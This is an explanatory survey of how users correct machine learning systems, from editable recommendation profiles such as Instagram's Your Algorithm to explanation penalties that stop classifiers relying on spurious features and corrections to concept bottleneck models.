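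A critique moves the user's vector along the direction. Suppose a viewer's vector is (1, 0.2) and the direction for "funny" is (0.6, 0.8). When the viewer asks for something funnier, the system adds the two and gets (1.6, 1.0). Each film's score therefore rises by exactly its funniness:

| Film | Vector | Score before | Funniness | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heist film | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
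| Road movie | (2, 2) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Farce | (1, 3) | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The road movie overtakes the heist film. The farce is the funniest of the three but stays last because it is furthest from the viewer's usual taste. If the system added the direction five times instead of once, the farce would come first, scoring 16.6 to the road movie's 16.4. The size of the step determines whether viewers get a somewhat funnier version of what they usually watch or the funniest film available. The people who found Semantic Sanity's term buttons too strong were objecting to large steps like this one.

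A second viewer might have the same tastes but find nothing funny in the heist film's dry banter. For this viewer, the direction for "funny" might be (−0.6, 0.8). The same request then gives the heist film 1.2, the road movie 2.8 and the farce 3.4, so the farce comes first. If all viewers shared one direction, this viewer would have got the road movie. The 2022 method is meant to detect which tags people use subjectively and to learn separate meanings of them for different users. The paper leaves open how to connect such terms to facts about a product, for example "compact" to its dimensions or "inexpensive" to its price.

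Like Semantic Sanity's average of 100 papers, a direction learned from examples also reflects anything else those examples share, such as being short or recent.

Some researchers now find the directions first and name them afterwards. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) describes a method that trains a recommender as usual, then attaches a second network called a sparse autoencoder. This network re-expresses the recommender's internal numbers as units, only a few of which are active at a time. The system labels each unit by the items that activate it and offers the labelled units to the user as a "control panel". Many units matched recognisable concepts, although training used no item descriptions, and the added network could preserve the recommender's accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) applies the approach to recommenders that use the order of a user's past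 choices, and reports that adjusting a unit had effects consistent with its interpretation.

Every control on such a panel corresponds to something the recommender computes, which is not true of Semantic Sanity's terms. But the user can adjust only the features the autoencoder learned, and these may not include one for "violent".

### Profiles written in words

A critique usually applies to one search. A profile persists, so a correction to it should carry over to later recommendations.

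LACE, a system that Mysore, Jasim and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a short list of concepts as the user's profile. It retrieves the concepts using documents the user has read, and builds a vector for each concept from those same documents. The vector for "fairness", for example, depends on which papers about fairness the user chose. LACE recommends new documents by comparing them with the concept vectors, so the profile also explains the recommendations. Users can select or deselect concepts, as *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) describes, and the change directly affects what LACE recommends.

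TEARS (Penaloza et al., 2024) replaces the list with a written summary of the user's preferences. A recommender trained only on viewing histories cannot use text, so TEARS turns the summary into a vector. During training, it aligns the vectors of summaries with the vectors produced from the same users' histories. This is meant to place an edited summary's vector near those of people the summary would fit, for whom the recommender already has sensible suggestions. How well this works depends on the alignment, which users can't inspect.

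Other designs let users delete or change items in their history. These designs don't need a vocabulary, but users have to work out which of their past clicks caused the problem.

Editing a prose profile can also disturb preferences that the user meant to keep, particularly if a language model does the rewriting. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports a test of this on customer profiles from the clothing retailer H&M. Each edit added or removed a colour or a product category. For every type of edit, two language models judged that all the other preferences had kept their meaning and no new ones had appeared in at least 98% of cases. The test covered only the profiles. A small edit that leaves the other preferences intact could still change the recommendations in ways the user did not want.

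### Instagram's editable topics

Instagram calls its version Your Algorithm. It launched the feature in the United States on December 10, 2025, for Reels, its short videos (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). It extended the feature to Explore, the page for discovering new content, in April 2026, and to the main feed on June 10.

Instagram has a panel that shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics it has inferred from their activity. They can remove a topic or type in topics they want to see more or less of, and a change in one part of the app applies to the others. Since June, some recommended posts have also carried a label such as "From Running" or "From Street Style". Users can tap the label to see related posts or update the preference. The label resembles the terms in Semantic Sanity because it explains one recommendation and lets users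 respond right there, but on Instagram the response is saved to a lasting profile.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, presented the June extension as a way to give people more agency. In a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, he wrote that main feeds are now "mostly" made up of "accounts you never decided to follow". Yet users cannot ask the tool for more posts from the accounts they do follow, as Bell (2026) noted in the headline of *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*. They also cannot ask for fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

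Neither request is about a topic, and the panel accepts only topics. Instagram certainly has a record of whom each person follows, but the panel's explanatory vocabulary doesn't include it. People who want posts only from accounts they follow can switch to a "Following" view, which shows the newest posts first, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*. This lets them leave the ranked feed, but they can't use Your Algorithm to change the mix within it.

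Later in June, Instagram began testing more ways to reach the panel. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, describes one that lets users open it by pulling down the home screen and another that places topic controls between Reels. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas "might not work". Hutchinson objected that they failed to address some of users' biggest requests. The proposals would make the existing terms easier to find but would not add the missing ones.

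Meta brought Your Algorithm to Facebook in October 2026, where it covers both the feed and Reels, according to *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026). Facebook users can also add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026).

### Does the ranking use the listed topics?

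A list of topics could be a summary made after the fact, with no influence on the feed. Meta's general descriptions of its recommenders don't show whether this is the case. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, for example, explains that several models work together and that their input signals change frequently. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, October 2026), by the Meta team that built the underlying system, is more specific. It describes how the list is produced and what an edit to it does.

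A language model reads a condensed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests. The system then searches the user's history for events that support each proposal, such as videos on that subject, and discards proposals with too little support. The team chose a minimum of three events. Compared with no minimum, this raised the share of retained interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but reduced the share of the reference profile they covered from 46.2% to 28.7%. Users see a ranked selection of the retained interests.

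When 393 users reviewed 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. In 41% of the rejections, the user had watched such content but had no personal interest in it, and in another 29% the interest had been temporary. The user's viewing history supported these interests, but the system drew the wrong conclusion from it. More viewing data of the same kind might only have strengthened the mistake, whereas a user can correct it by deleting one word.

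Suppose a user now adds "painting". The system uses the word in a text search for videos, and also turns it into a vector and looks for videos with similar vectors. If the user has watched painting videos before, the system looks for others that appeal to the same audience. The videos it finds join the ordinary candidates. They get a temporary bonus in the ranking, and the system can reserve a few of the top positions for them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, likewise reports that new interests on Facebook get extra weight for a limited period. The system also tracks how much painting the user has seen lately, so that the topic doesn't take up too much of the feed.

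The edit itself never changes the recommender's learned parameters, and in this it resembles the overlay that Daly and colleagues built for loan decisions. Such an overlay tends to fall behind, so this design also adds the user's reactions to the painting videos to the recommender's ordinary training data, from which the recommender can gradually learn the interest. The system stores the user's own additions and removals separately from its inferences, and later inferences cannot overwrite them.

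So the listed topics affect which videos the system considers and how it ranks them, but other things do too. Guo and colleagues say explicitly that the list does not show everything the recommender has learned about a person. In one of their evaluations, the system could link only 54.4% of the events in users' histories to any retained interest. The recommender may still learn from the other events, and users have no term they can use to object to what it learns from them. The system also uses more interests than it displays. It rejects some of the topics that users type, because it applies the same policy checks to them as to inferred interests, and it shows an error message when a typed topic fails.

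### What happens after an edit

Among Instagram users who watched more than ten videos after adding an interest, the average user received a matching video the same day for 79.6% of newly added interests. A separate AI model examined the videos themselves and judged that 87.2% of the recommendations the system had matched to added interests were on topic.

The first figure overstates what the edits achieved, since people often add topics the recommender would have shown them anyway. To measure the edits' own effect, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with successive parts of the system switched off. With all parts off, the share of new interests that got a same-day match fell by 33.5 percentage points.

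| Part switched off | Further loss in same-day matches |
|---|---|
| Ranking bonus for new interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Search for matching videos | 13.7 points |

The largest loss came from removing the search, though the losses might have been divided differently if the team had removed the parts in another order. A bonus can only help videos already among the candidates, so a recommender that only reweighted its usual candidates would have met fewer requests. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that a little under half of new interests would have had a match without any of these parts, though the two studies counted matches slightly differently.

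This is why personal impressions are weak evidence about such controls. Engadget's reporter added snowboarding to the list and was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adapt. The edit may well have caused the change, but some of those clips might have appeared anyway. The reporter also noticed that Instagram had tagged a skiing clip as "snowboarding". Unless someone checked the video, this grounding error would be counted as a success.

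Removing a topic completely is harder. The standard filter blocks videos in the same cluster as the unwanted topic, but related ones can get through. In another randomised test, the team added a penalty for ordinary recommendations that resembled a suppressed topic. Compared with the standard filter, this reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared on the same day by 11.8%, and the reduction was 24.0% after 28 days. The paper does not report how often suppressed topics reappeared with the standard filter alone. Someone who removes "reality TV" can expect to see less of it, but may still see some.

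Users had mixed reactions to the content they requested. They liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched a topic they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching ones within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. People may ask for topics that they approve of more than they enjoy, or the system may choose worse videos when it has less data about users' behaviour. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two groups of videos differed in other ways. Still, a service that judged edits by viewing time alone might conclude that users were better off without them.

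Meta made all these measurements itself. The randomised tests are a good way to find out whether an edit changes the feed, but outsiders can't repeat them without access to comparable accounts with and without the edit. Outside researchers have reported less favourable results for other platforms' controls. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report by Ricks and McCrosky, described YouTube's user controls as "ineffective".

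## How is a model told that it used the wrong evidence?

Users who delete a topic on Instagram are stating a preference, which they know best, but other corrections concern facts. A model may rely on evidence irrelevant to the question, which is hardest to notice when its answers are right. One neural network classified sugar beet leaves as healthy or diseased with 99% accuracy, but it identified the diseased leaves by the jelly underneath them. Label feedback can't fix this, because marking each answer "right" only reinforces the model's use of the jelly.

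When a model reaches the right answer using the wrong evidence, researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to unrelated signals. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss it. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the test examples often contain the same misleading feature as the training examples. The model then scores well until someone uses it where that feature is missing.

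### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

In active learning, a program picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, and a person labels them without seeing the program's predictions or the reasons for them. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) describes a procedure called explanatory interactive learning, in which the program also shows the person its prediction for each example and an explanation, such as highlighted words or pixels.

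If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label and does not have to correct the explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have counted. If both are right, the user has nothing to correct. The program then retrains and picks another example.

The user only has to recognise a bad reason, without supplying a good one, but even this can be difficult at the start. Teso and Kersting (2018) warn in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that a model's early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to irrelevant parts of an example.

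### Examples in which the wrong evidence varies

CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting built on this procedure, turns each correction into new training examples. When the user marks a feature as irrelevant, CAIPI copies the example several times, changes that feature in each copy and keeps the label. If a classifier recognises horses by a photographer's tag in the corner, the copies have scrambled corners but keep the label "horse".

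A classifier with two features shows why this works. Suppose it computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and only x₁ is relevant. The user marks x₂, and CAIPI makes one copy with x₂ = 0 and another with x₂ = 5. If the two copies must get the same score, then 5w₂ = 0, so w₂ has to be zero. Training actually requires only that they get the same label, so the copies push w₂ towards zero without guaranteeing that it gets there.

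Teso and Kersting tested the method on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, and in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a neural network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one counterexample for every training picture raised its accuracy to 82%, and adding five raised it to 86%. A simulated user had marked the patch perfectly in every picture, which is far more work than a person would do.

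How well the corrections work also depends on the type of model. In a puzzle with coloured squares, two different rules fitted all the examples, and the simulated user's corrections favoured one of them. The corrections had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but a similar classifier that tends to use few features moved clearly towards the user's rule.

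### A penalty for using marked features

CAIPI works with any model that can learn from examples, but the copies take up storage and lengthen training. An explanation penalty avoids them by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a loss with three parts:

loss = answers + λ₁ × reasons + λ₂ × size

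answers = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ

reasons = Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

size = Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the training examples, k the possible classes and j the input features, such as pixels. The first part is the usual loss for a classifier, which shrinks as the model gives the right classes higher probabilities. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for that example.

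The second part contains the user's corrections. Aₙⱼ is 1 if the user has marked feature j as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The value of that feature is xₙⱼ, and ∂/∂xₙⱼ is the input gradient, the rate at which the model's log probabilities change as that value alone changes. A large gradient at a marked feature means that the model is sensitive to something it should ignore. Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. The third part keeps the model's parameters θᵢ small, a common precaution in training. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count.

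Suppose a logistic regression classifier turns a weighted sum of two leaf features, spots and background, into a probability of disease p. The gradient at the background is (1 − 2p) times the background's weight. If p is 0.9 and the weight is 2, the gradient is −1.6, and the penalty is (−1.6)² = 2.56 before multiplication by λ₁. If training cuts the weight to 0.2 and increases the spots' contribution to keep p at 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.03.

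Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of features that a person has marked as irrelevant. They don't try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, which can properly be small because a small change to a clear case shouldn't alter the answer. They use a penalty instead of deleting the marked features because the person's marks may be imprecise.

λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out examples, and if those examples contain the same flaw, the most accurate model may be one that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the model ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

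They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with grey patches like those in the clothing pictures. The network scored 96% on ordinary digits but only 55% when the patches were misleading, and marking the patches restored the ordinary score. In another test, two rules fitted a set of small coloured images equally well, and marking about 5% of the images was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Marking 50 images, or 0.2%, was enough if every training step included some of them.

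Ross and colleagues also describe a method that works without marks. The system trains a model, then trains another with a penalty for using the features that the first used most, so the second has to find different evidence. An expert can then choose among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model ignored the patches well enough to match the ordinary score, though a later one partly relied on them again.

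### The sugar beet leaves

The clothing and digit experiments used flaws that the researchers had planted. In 2020, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues tried an explanation penalty on a flaw that had arisen by accident (*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*). They infected sugar beet plants with the fungus that causes Cercospora leaf spot, cut small discs from the leaves, and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed each disc on five successive days with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some outside the visible range. The data consisted of 504 samples from healthy plants and 1,906 from infected ones, about half of which had visible spots.

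The network's balanced accuracy was 99%. This measure averages the accuracy on healthy and on infected samples, so guessing scores 50%. The team found the result suspicious for such a difficult task and produced heatmaps of the regions that influenced each answer. For healthy samples the network used the leaf, but for infected ones it used the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

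A plant physiologist looked at the heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The team used this one judgement to make a mask for every image, covering everything except the leaf, and retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. The physiologist didn't have to know what the right evidence was, which is useful because even experts can't be sure what to look for in the early stages of the disease.

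After retraining, the heatmaps showed that the network was using the leaf, especially the spots. The team had no images without the agar clue, so it replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average.

| Background in the test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

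The fall from 99% to 95% is not evidence of harm, because the original test images still contained the clue the network had learned to ignore. The other two rows are better evidence that the network relied less on the background, though they don't show how well it would do on leaves in a field. The heatmaps are weaker evidence, because the team chose λ₁ by checking which value made them look right.

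The team tried the same correction on a second network, which used ordinary colour versions of the images, but none of the λ₁ values they tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, completely removed its reliance on the background. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to a lack of good alternative evidence in the colour images, since the first network drew mainly on wavelengths that those images leave out.

People seem to care about the reasons behind right answers. In an online study, Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated AI system that improved until it classified every image correctly. Participants who saw explanations that settled on a wrong rule trusted the system less than those who saw the right rule or no explanations. The participants watched the system but could not correct it.

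### "Ignore the colour"

The physiologist's advice was easy to draw as a mask because the leaf and the background occupy different pixels. A mask can't separate an object's colour from its shape, since both occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates the problem with coloured digits. Every digit had its own colour in the training images, and a network that learned the colours scored 100% on those images but 23% when the colours no longer matched the digits. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the heatmap highlighted the zero, which was the right place to look, so a user had no wrong pixels to mark.

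Recoloured copies of the digits would help, as in CAIPI, but someone has to make them. Marks on a heatmap don't show that colour is what should change. Stammer and colleagues wanted to let users say "never focus on the color to make your decision".

They built scenes of simple three-dimensional objects and sorted the scenes into three classes. A scene belonged to the first class if it contained a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training scenes the large cube was always grey. They then compared two kinds of model. One was an ordinary image network, which a simulated user corrected by outlining the relevant objects exactly. The other first turned each scene into a table listing every object's shape, size, colour and material, and then classified the scene from the table. The simulated user corrected this model by marking the relevant entries in the table.

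| Model | Accuracy with the flaw present | Accuracy with the flaw removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, corrected heatmaps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Table-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Table-based model, corrected table entries | 100% | 91.3% |

Correcting the heatmaps made them highlight the right objects much more clearly, but accuracy on the scenes without the flaw hardly changed. The network was focusing on the cube but still using its grey color. Pixel corrections did help on a larger dataset with seven classes, where they raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%. Table corrections raised accuracy there from 91.0% to 95.0%.

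A person can also use the table to apply one correction to every scene. Stammer and colleagues tested the rule that the model should never use grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes had equal numbers of test scenes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The full set of marks, which also showed the model what to use, raised overall accuracy much more.

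Both corrections relied on a part of the model that had learned from labelled scenes to recognise shapes and colours almost perfectly. Few real tasks come with such labels.

### Striking out a concept and retraining

Concept bottleneck models calculate an answer from concepts a person can inspect, and some find these concepts without labels for each image. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to strike out unsuitable concepts. In one task, the models had to distinguish waterbirds from land birds in pictures where most waterbirds appeared over water and most land birds over land. The concepts were words and phrases such as "beach" in one model, Post-hoc CBM, and groups of similar image patches in another, PIP-Net.

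Removing the concept "beach" may not be enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on backgrounds may have learned little about birds. Retraining on the same pictures can also make the model rely on other background concepts. In one case, ordinary retraining introduced "water" and "bamboo" after the original background concepts had been removed.

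Enouen and Galhotra's remedy, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the rejected concepts no longer help predict the label. It uses the model's concept scores to estimate how strongly each rejected concept is present in each picture, then weights the pictures accordingly. Suppose 45 of 50 waterbirds appear over water and 5 over land, and the reverse is true of 50 land birds. Shuffling the labels at random would leave about 25 pictures in each combination of bird and background. CBDebug gives each waterbird over water a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and each waterbird over land a weight of 25/5, or 5. Both groups now count as 25 pictures, so the background no longer helps predict the bird.

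A few pictures with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also blends rejected concepts into pictures with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird over water. The label stays the same, as in CAIPI.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for the birds, meaning accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

| Version | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
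|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM considerably worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this model was more vulnerable because it used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. CBDebug did best on PIP-Net, but on Post-hoc CBM the weights alone scored 55.6%, slightly better than the full method. Both versions had a standard deviation of about 16 points on that model.

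A language model can also choose which concepts to remove. With its choices, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's accuracy on the bird images to 58.3%, compared with 2.5% when the concepts were only removed. Such gains can reduce accuracy for other groups. On photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

CBDebug lets users reject a concept only for the whole task, so they can't mark it as misleading for one class but useful for another. CBDebug also needs the rejected concepts to be soundly grounded.

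### When only the explanation improves

An explanation penalty rewards a model for producing better explanations, so better explanations afterwards are weak evidence that the model has changed its reasons. The grey cubes are one example. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) provides another from brain scans. The penalty in that study trained the model to make its heatmap move with the image when the image was flipped or cropped, without using any marks from people.

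The heatmaps did move towards the tumours, with the hottest point falling inside the tumour in 36% of scans, up from 27%. Akter and colleagues then altered the scans to test whether the highlighted areas mattered to the answer. The score for restoring pixels to a blank image in order of their supposed importance improved from 0.73 to 0.78. The score for deleting pixels in that order worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and the score for removing whole regions stayed at 0.57.

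The results of these tests depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and the team trained with only one random seed. The mixed results therefore don't rule out a real improvement, but it would have looked much clearer from the heatmaps alone. This difference between the heatmaps and the tests matters especially for these scans, because earlier work had shown that information outside the tumour can reveal its type.

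Gradients are also noisy measures of what a model relies on. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) introduces a penalty that allows for this noise. Models trained with it were about 6 points more accurate on average than those trained with earlier methods, and the penalty could work when only 20% of the training examples were marked.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

A grey patch in the corner is an easy flaw to correct because it is always a patch, it has nothing to do with the object, and the researchers know exactly where it is. Natural flaws can be harder to find, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many correction methods require the user to know about the flaw beforehand.

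*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports that every method it tested improved both accuracy and explanations, though according to Teso and colleagues, none was best on every measure. But Enouen and Galhotra found no gain in worst-group accuracy on the birds when they tried an earlier method that penalises a model for responding to rejected image patches.

The test on skin lesions suggests that realistic images can be much harder. It used AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 50 is random and 100 is perfect. Post-hoc CBM started at 39.3. CBDebug, using a language model's choices, raised the score to 58.0, which is a large improvement, but the classifier was still poor.

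Delzer and Bender compared five methods in 2026 under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, with few images and very few examples that lacked the misleading feature. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which finds small changes to an image that would flip the model's answer and adds the changed images to the training data. Bender helped develop this method, so other researchers need to confirm the result. Some of the datasets were artificial and others real, but the researchers had strengthened the flaws in all of them.

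The other four methods needed to know which images contained the misleading feature. Labelling them by hand is often impractical. An automatic tool that groups similar heatmaps, similar to the one used on the sugar beet leaves, struggled with complex features and very small groups. Choosing settings such as penalty strength was also unreliable, because the held-out data contained so few examples without the flaw.

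Some natural flaws also need a correction other than marking a feature as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It had learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care in the training data. Marking asthma as irrelevant would make the model treat these patients like everyone else, although they are at greater risk. A doctor would need to tell the model that asthma raises the risk, which a penalty on marked features cannot express. Ross and colleagues left penalties that specify a direction to future work.

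## What happens when a user corrects a concept the model misread?

A model can use the right evidence and still misread it in one case. For example, a model that grades knee arthritis may give bone spurs the right weight but miss the spur in one patient's x-ray. Retraining would be a slow way to fix one misreading. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that lets a radiologist correct the reading and get a new grade immediately.

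In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder g turns the input x into concept values, and a predictor f computes the answer from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Researchers use the term "concept intervention" for a person replacing one of the encoder's values.

Suppose the predictor is

severity = 0.5 + 2 × spur + 1 × narrowing

where "narrowing" refers to the space between the bones of the joint. For one x-ray, the encoder gives spur a value of 0.2 and narrowing a value of 0.9, so the severity is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.8. A radiologist who can see a spur sets its value to 1, and the severity becomes 0.5 + 2 + 0.9 = 3.4. The weights stay the same, and so does the encoder, which may miss the same kind of spur in the next patient.

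A correction like this would not work in a network that predicts both the concepts and the grade directly from the x-ray. The network could display the same list of findings, but editing the list would not change the grade.

An intervention changes the value the model assigns to a concept, not the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues give the example of knee swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling value could then make the predicted arthritis grade more accurate, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

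### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example needs an input x, the true concept values c and the right answer y. Once training is over, the model predicts the concepts itself. The full training loss is

loss = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where i indexes the examples and j the concepts. L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in a concept value, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

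Joint training minimises the whole loss at once. Sequential and independent training both fit the encoder to the concept labels. Sequential training then fits the predictor to the encoder's outputs, while independent training fits it to the true concept values.

How the predictor is trained affects how well corrections work. If the encoder usually gives real spurs a value of only 0.6, a sequentially trained predictor can learn to treat 0.6 as strong evidence. A radiologist who then sets the value to 1 may push the grade too high. An independently trained predictor learns from true values, the kind a radiologist supplies. In Koh and colleagues' tests on knee x-rays, independent training gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected and slightly worse results when none were.

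Some versions give the predictor an unbounded score for each concept instead of a probability, so no exact score corresponds to a user's "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and to the 5th for "no".

### Knees and birds

The knee model graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its root-mean-square error was between 0.42 and 0.44, depending on the training method, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For reasons Koh and colleagues could not explain, corrections helped less when the predictor was a weighted sum, as in the example above, than when it was a small neural network.

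In a jointly trained model with λ, the weight on the concepts, set to 0.01, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. With so little weight on the concepts, the predicted values did not match the concept names well.

The second task was to identify 200 bird species in photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The jointly trained model got the species wrong in 19.9% of photographs, and an ordinary network in 17.5%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap on the same photographs, with 91.9% accuracy for an ordinary network and 77.8% for the best concept-based model tested. On a set of animal photographs, the gap was less than one percentage point. The accuracy lost by making a model correctable therefore varies widely between tasks.

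A program, rather than a radiologist or birdwatcher, made these corrections by replacing the model's values with the true values from the dataset's labels. Koh and colleagues also idealised the bird labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. They call the bird results optimistic and say that only studies with people could show whether a radiologist and a model do better together than either does alone.

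Later experiments have also mostly used stored labels, so they measure the value of a correct answer, not how often people would give one. They have also relied heavily on the same bird dataset. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used it.

### Which concept should the person check first?

Few people would check 112 concepts for one photograph. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing where to start. The simplest useful rule starts with the concept whose predicted value ĉ is closest to 0.5:

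score = 1 / |ĉ − 0.5|

In the knee example, the spur scores 1/0.3 = 3.3 and narrowing scores 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the radiologist checks the spur first.

This rule ignores how much the concept matters to the answer. Another rule estimates how far the answer would move:

score = (1 − ĉ) × D(answer if absent, current answer) + ĉ × D(answer if present, current answer)

For a classifier, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For the knee formula, the change in severity can be used instead. Setting the spur to 0 would lower the severity by 0.4, and setting it to 1 would raise it by 1.6, so its score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. Narrowing scores only 0.18. If the model also had a calcification concept with a value of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1, it would rank first under the first rule but last under the second, with a score of 0.05.

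On the bird images, correcting the 12 most uncertain concepts halved the error, while correcting in random order took 43. The difference was smaller when one answer settled a whole group of concepts, such as every possible wing colour: halving the error took 7 of the 28 groups when the most uncertain were corrected first, and 11 in random order. On images of skin disease, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random order was smaller than the best rules' lead on the birds. The expected-change rule has to run the predictor about twice for every concept, but this normally costs far less than an expert's time.

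Both rules miss confident mistakes. If the encoder had given the spur a value of 0.01, its expected-change score would be about 0.04, and the radiologist would probably never reach it. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the concepts with the largest actual errors first. This worked exceptionally well on every dataset, but it requires already knowing the true values.

### Passing a correction on to related concepts

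In a standard concept bottleneck model, correcting a concept changes only that concept's value. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a yellow warbler whose main colour the model has misread. Once a user says the bird is mostly yellow, a yellow crown should become more likely too.

Their model learns how the concept scores vary together, in the form of a multivariate normal distribution. For two concepts, the update is

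new crown score = old crown score + (covariance ÷ variance of body score) × change in body score

Suppose the variance is 2, the covariance is 1.5, and the correction raises the body score from −1 to 2. If the crown score was −0.5, it becomes −0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 1.75. As probabilities, these crown scores correspond to about 38% and 85%. When the user corrects several concepts together, the same rule uses matrices:

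μ′ᵣ = μᵣ + Σᵣₛ Σₛₛ⁻¹ (η′ₛ − μₛ)

Here s stands for the corrected concepts and r for the remaining ones. μ holds the predicted scores, η′ₛ the corrected scores, and Σ the variances and covariances.

Koh and colleagues' percentiles can move a score in the wrong direction. If the body score is already above its 95th percentile, confirming that the body is yellow would lower the score, and the update would make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues only let the score move in the direction of the user's answer. They also keep the change within a range that is plausible given the model's uncertainty, so that one correction does not outweigh what the model inferred from the photograph.

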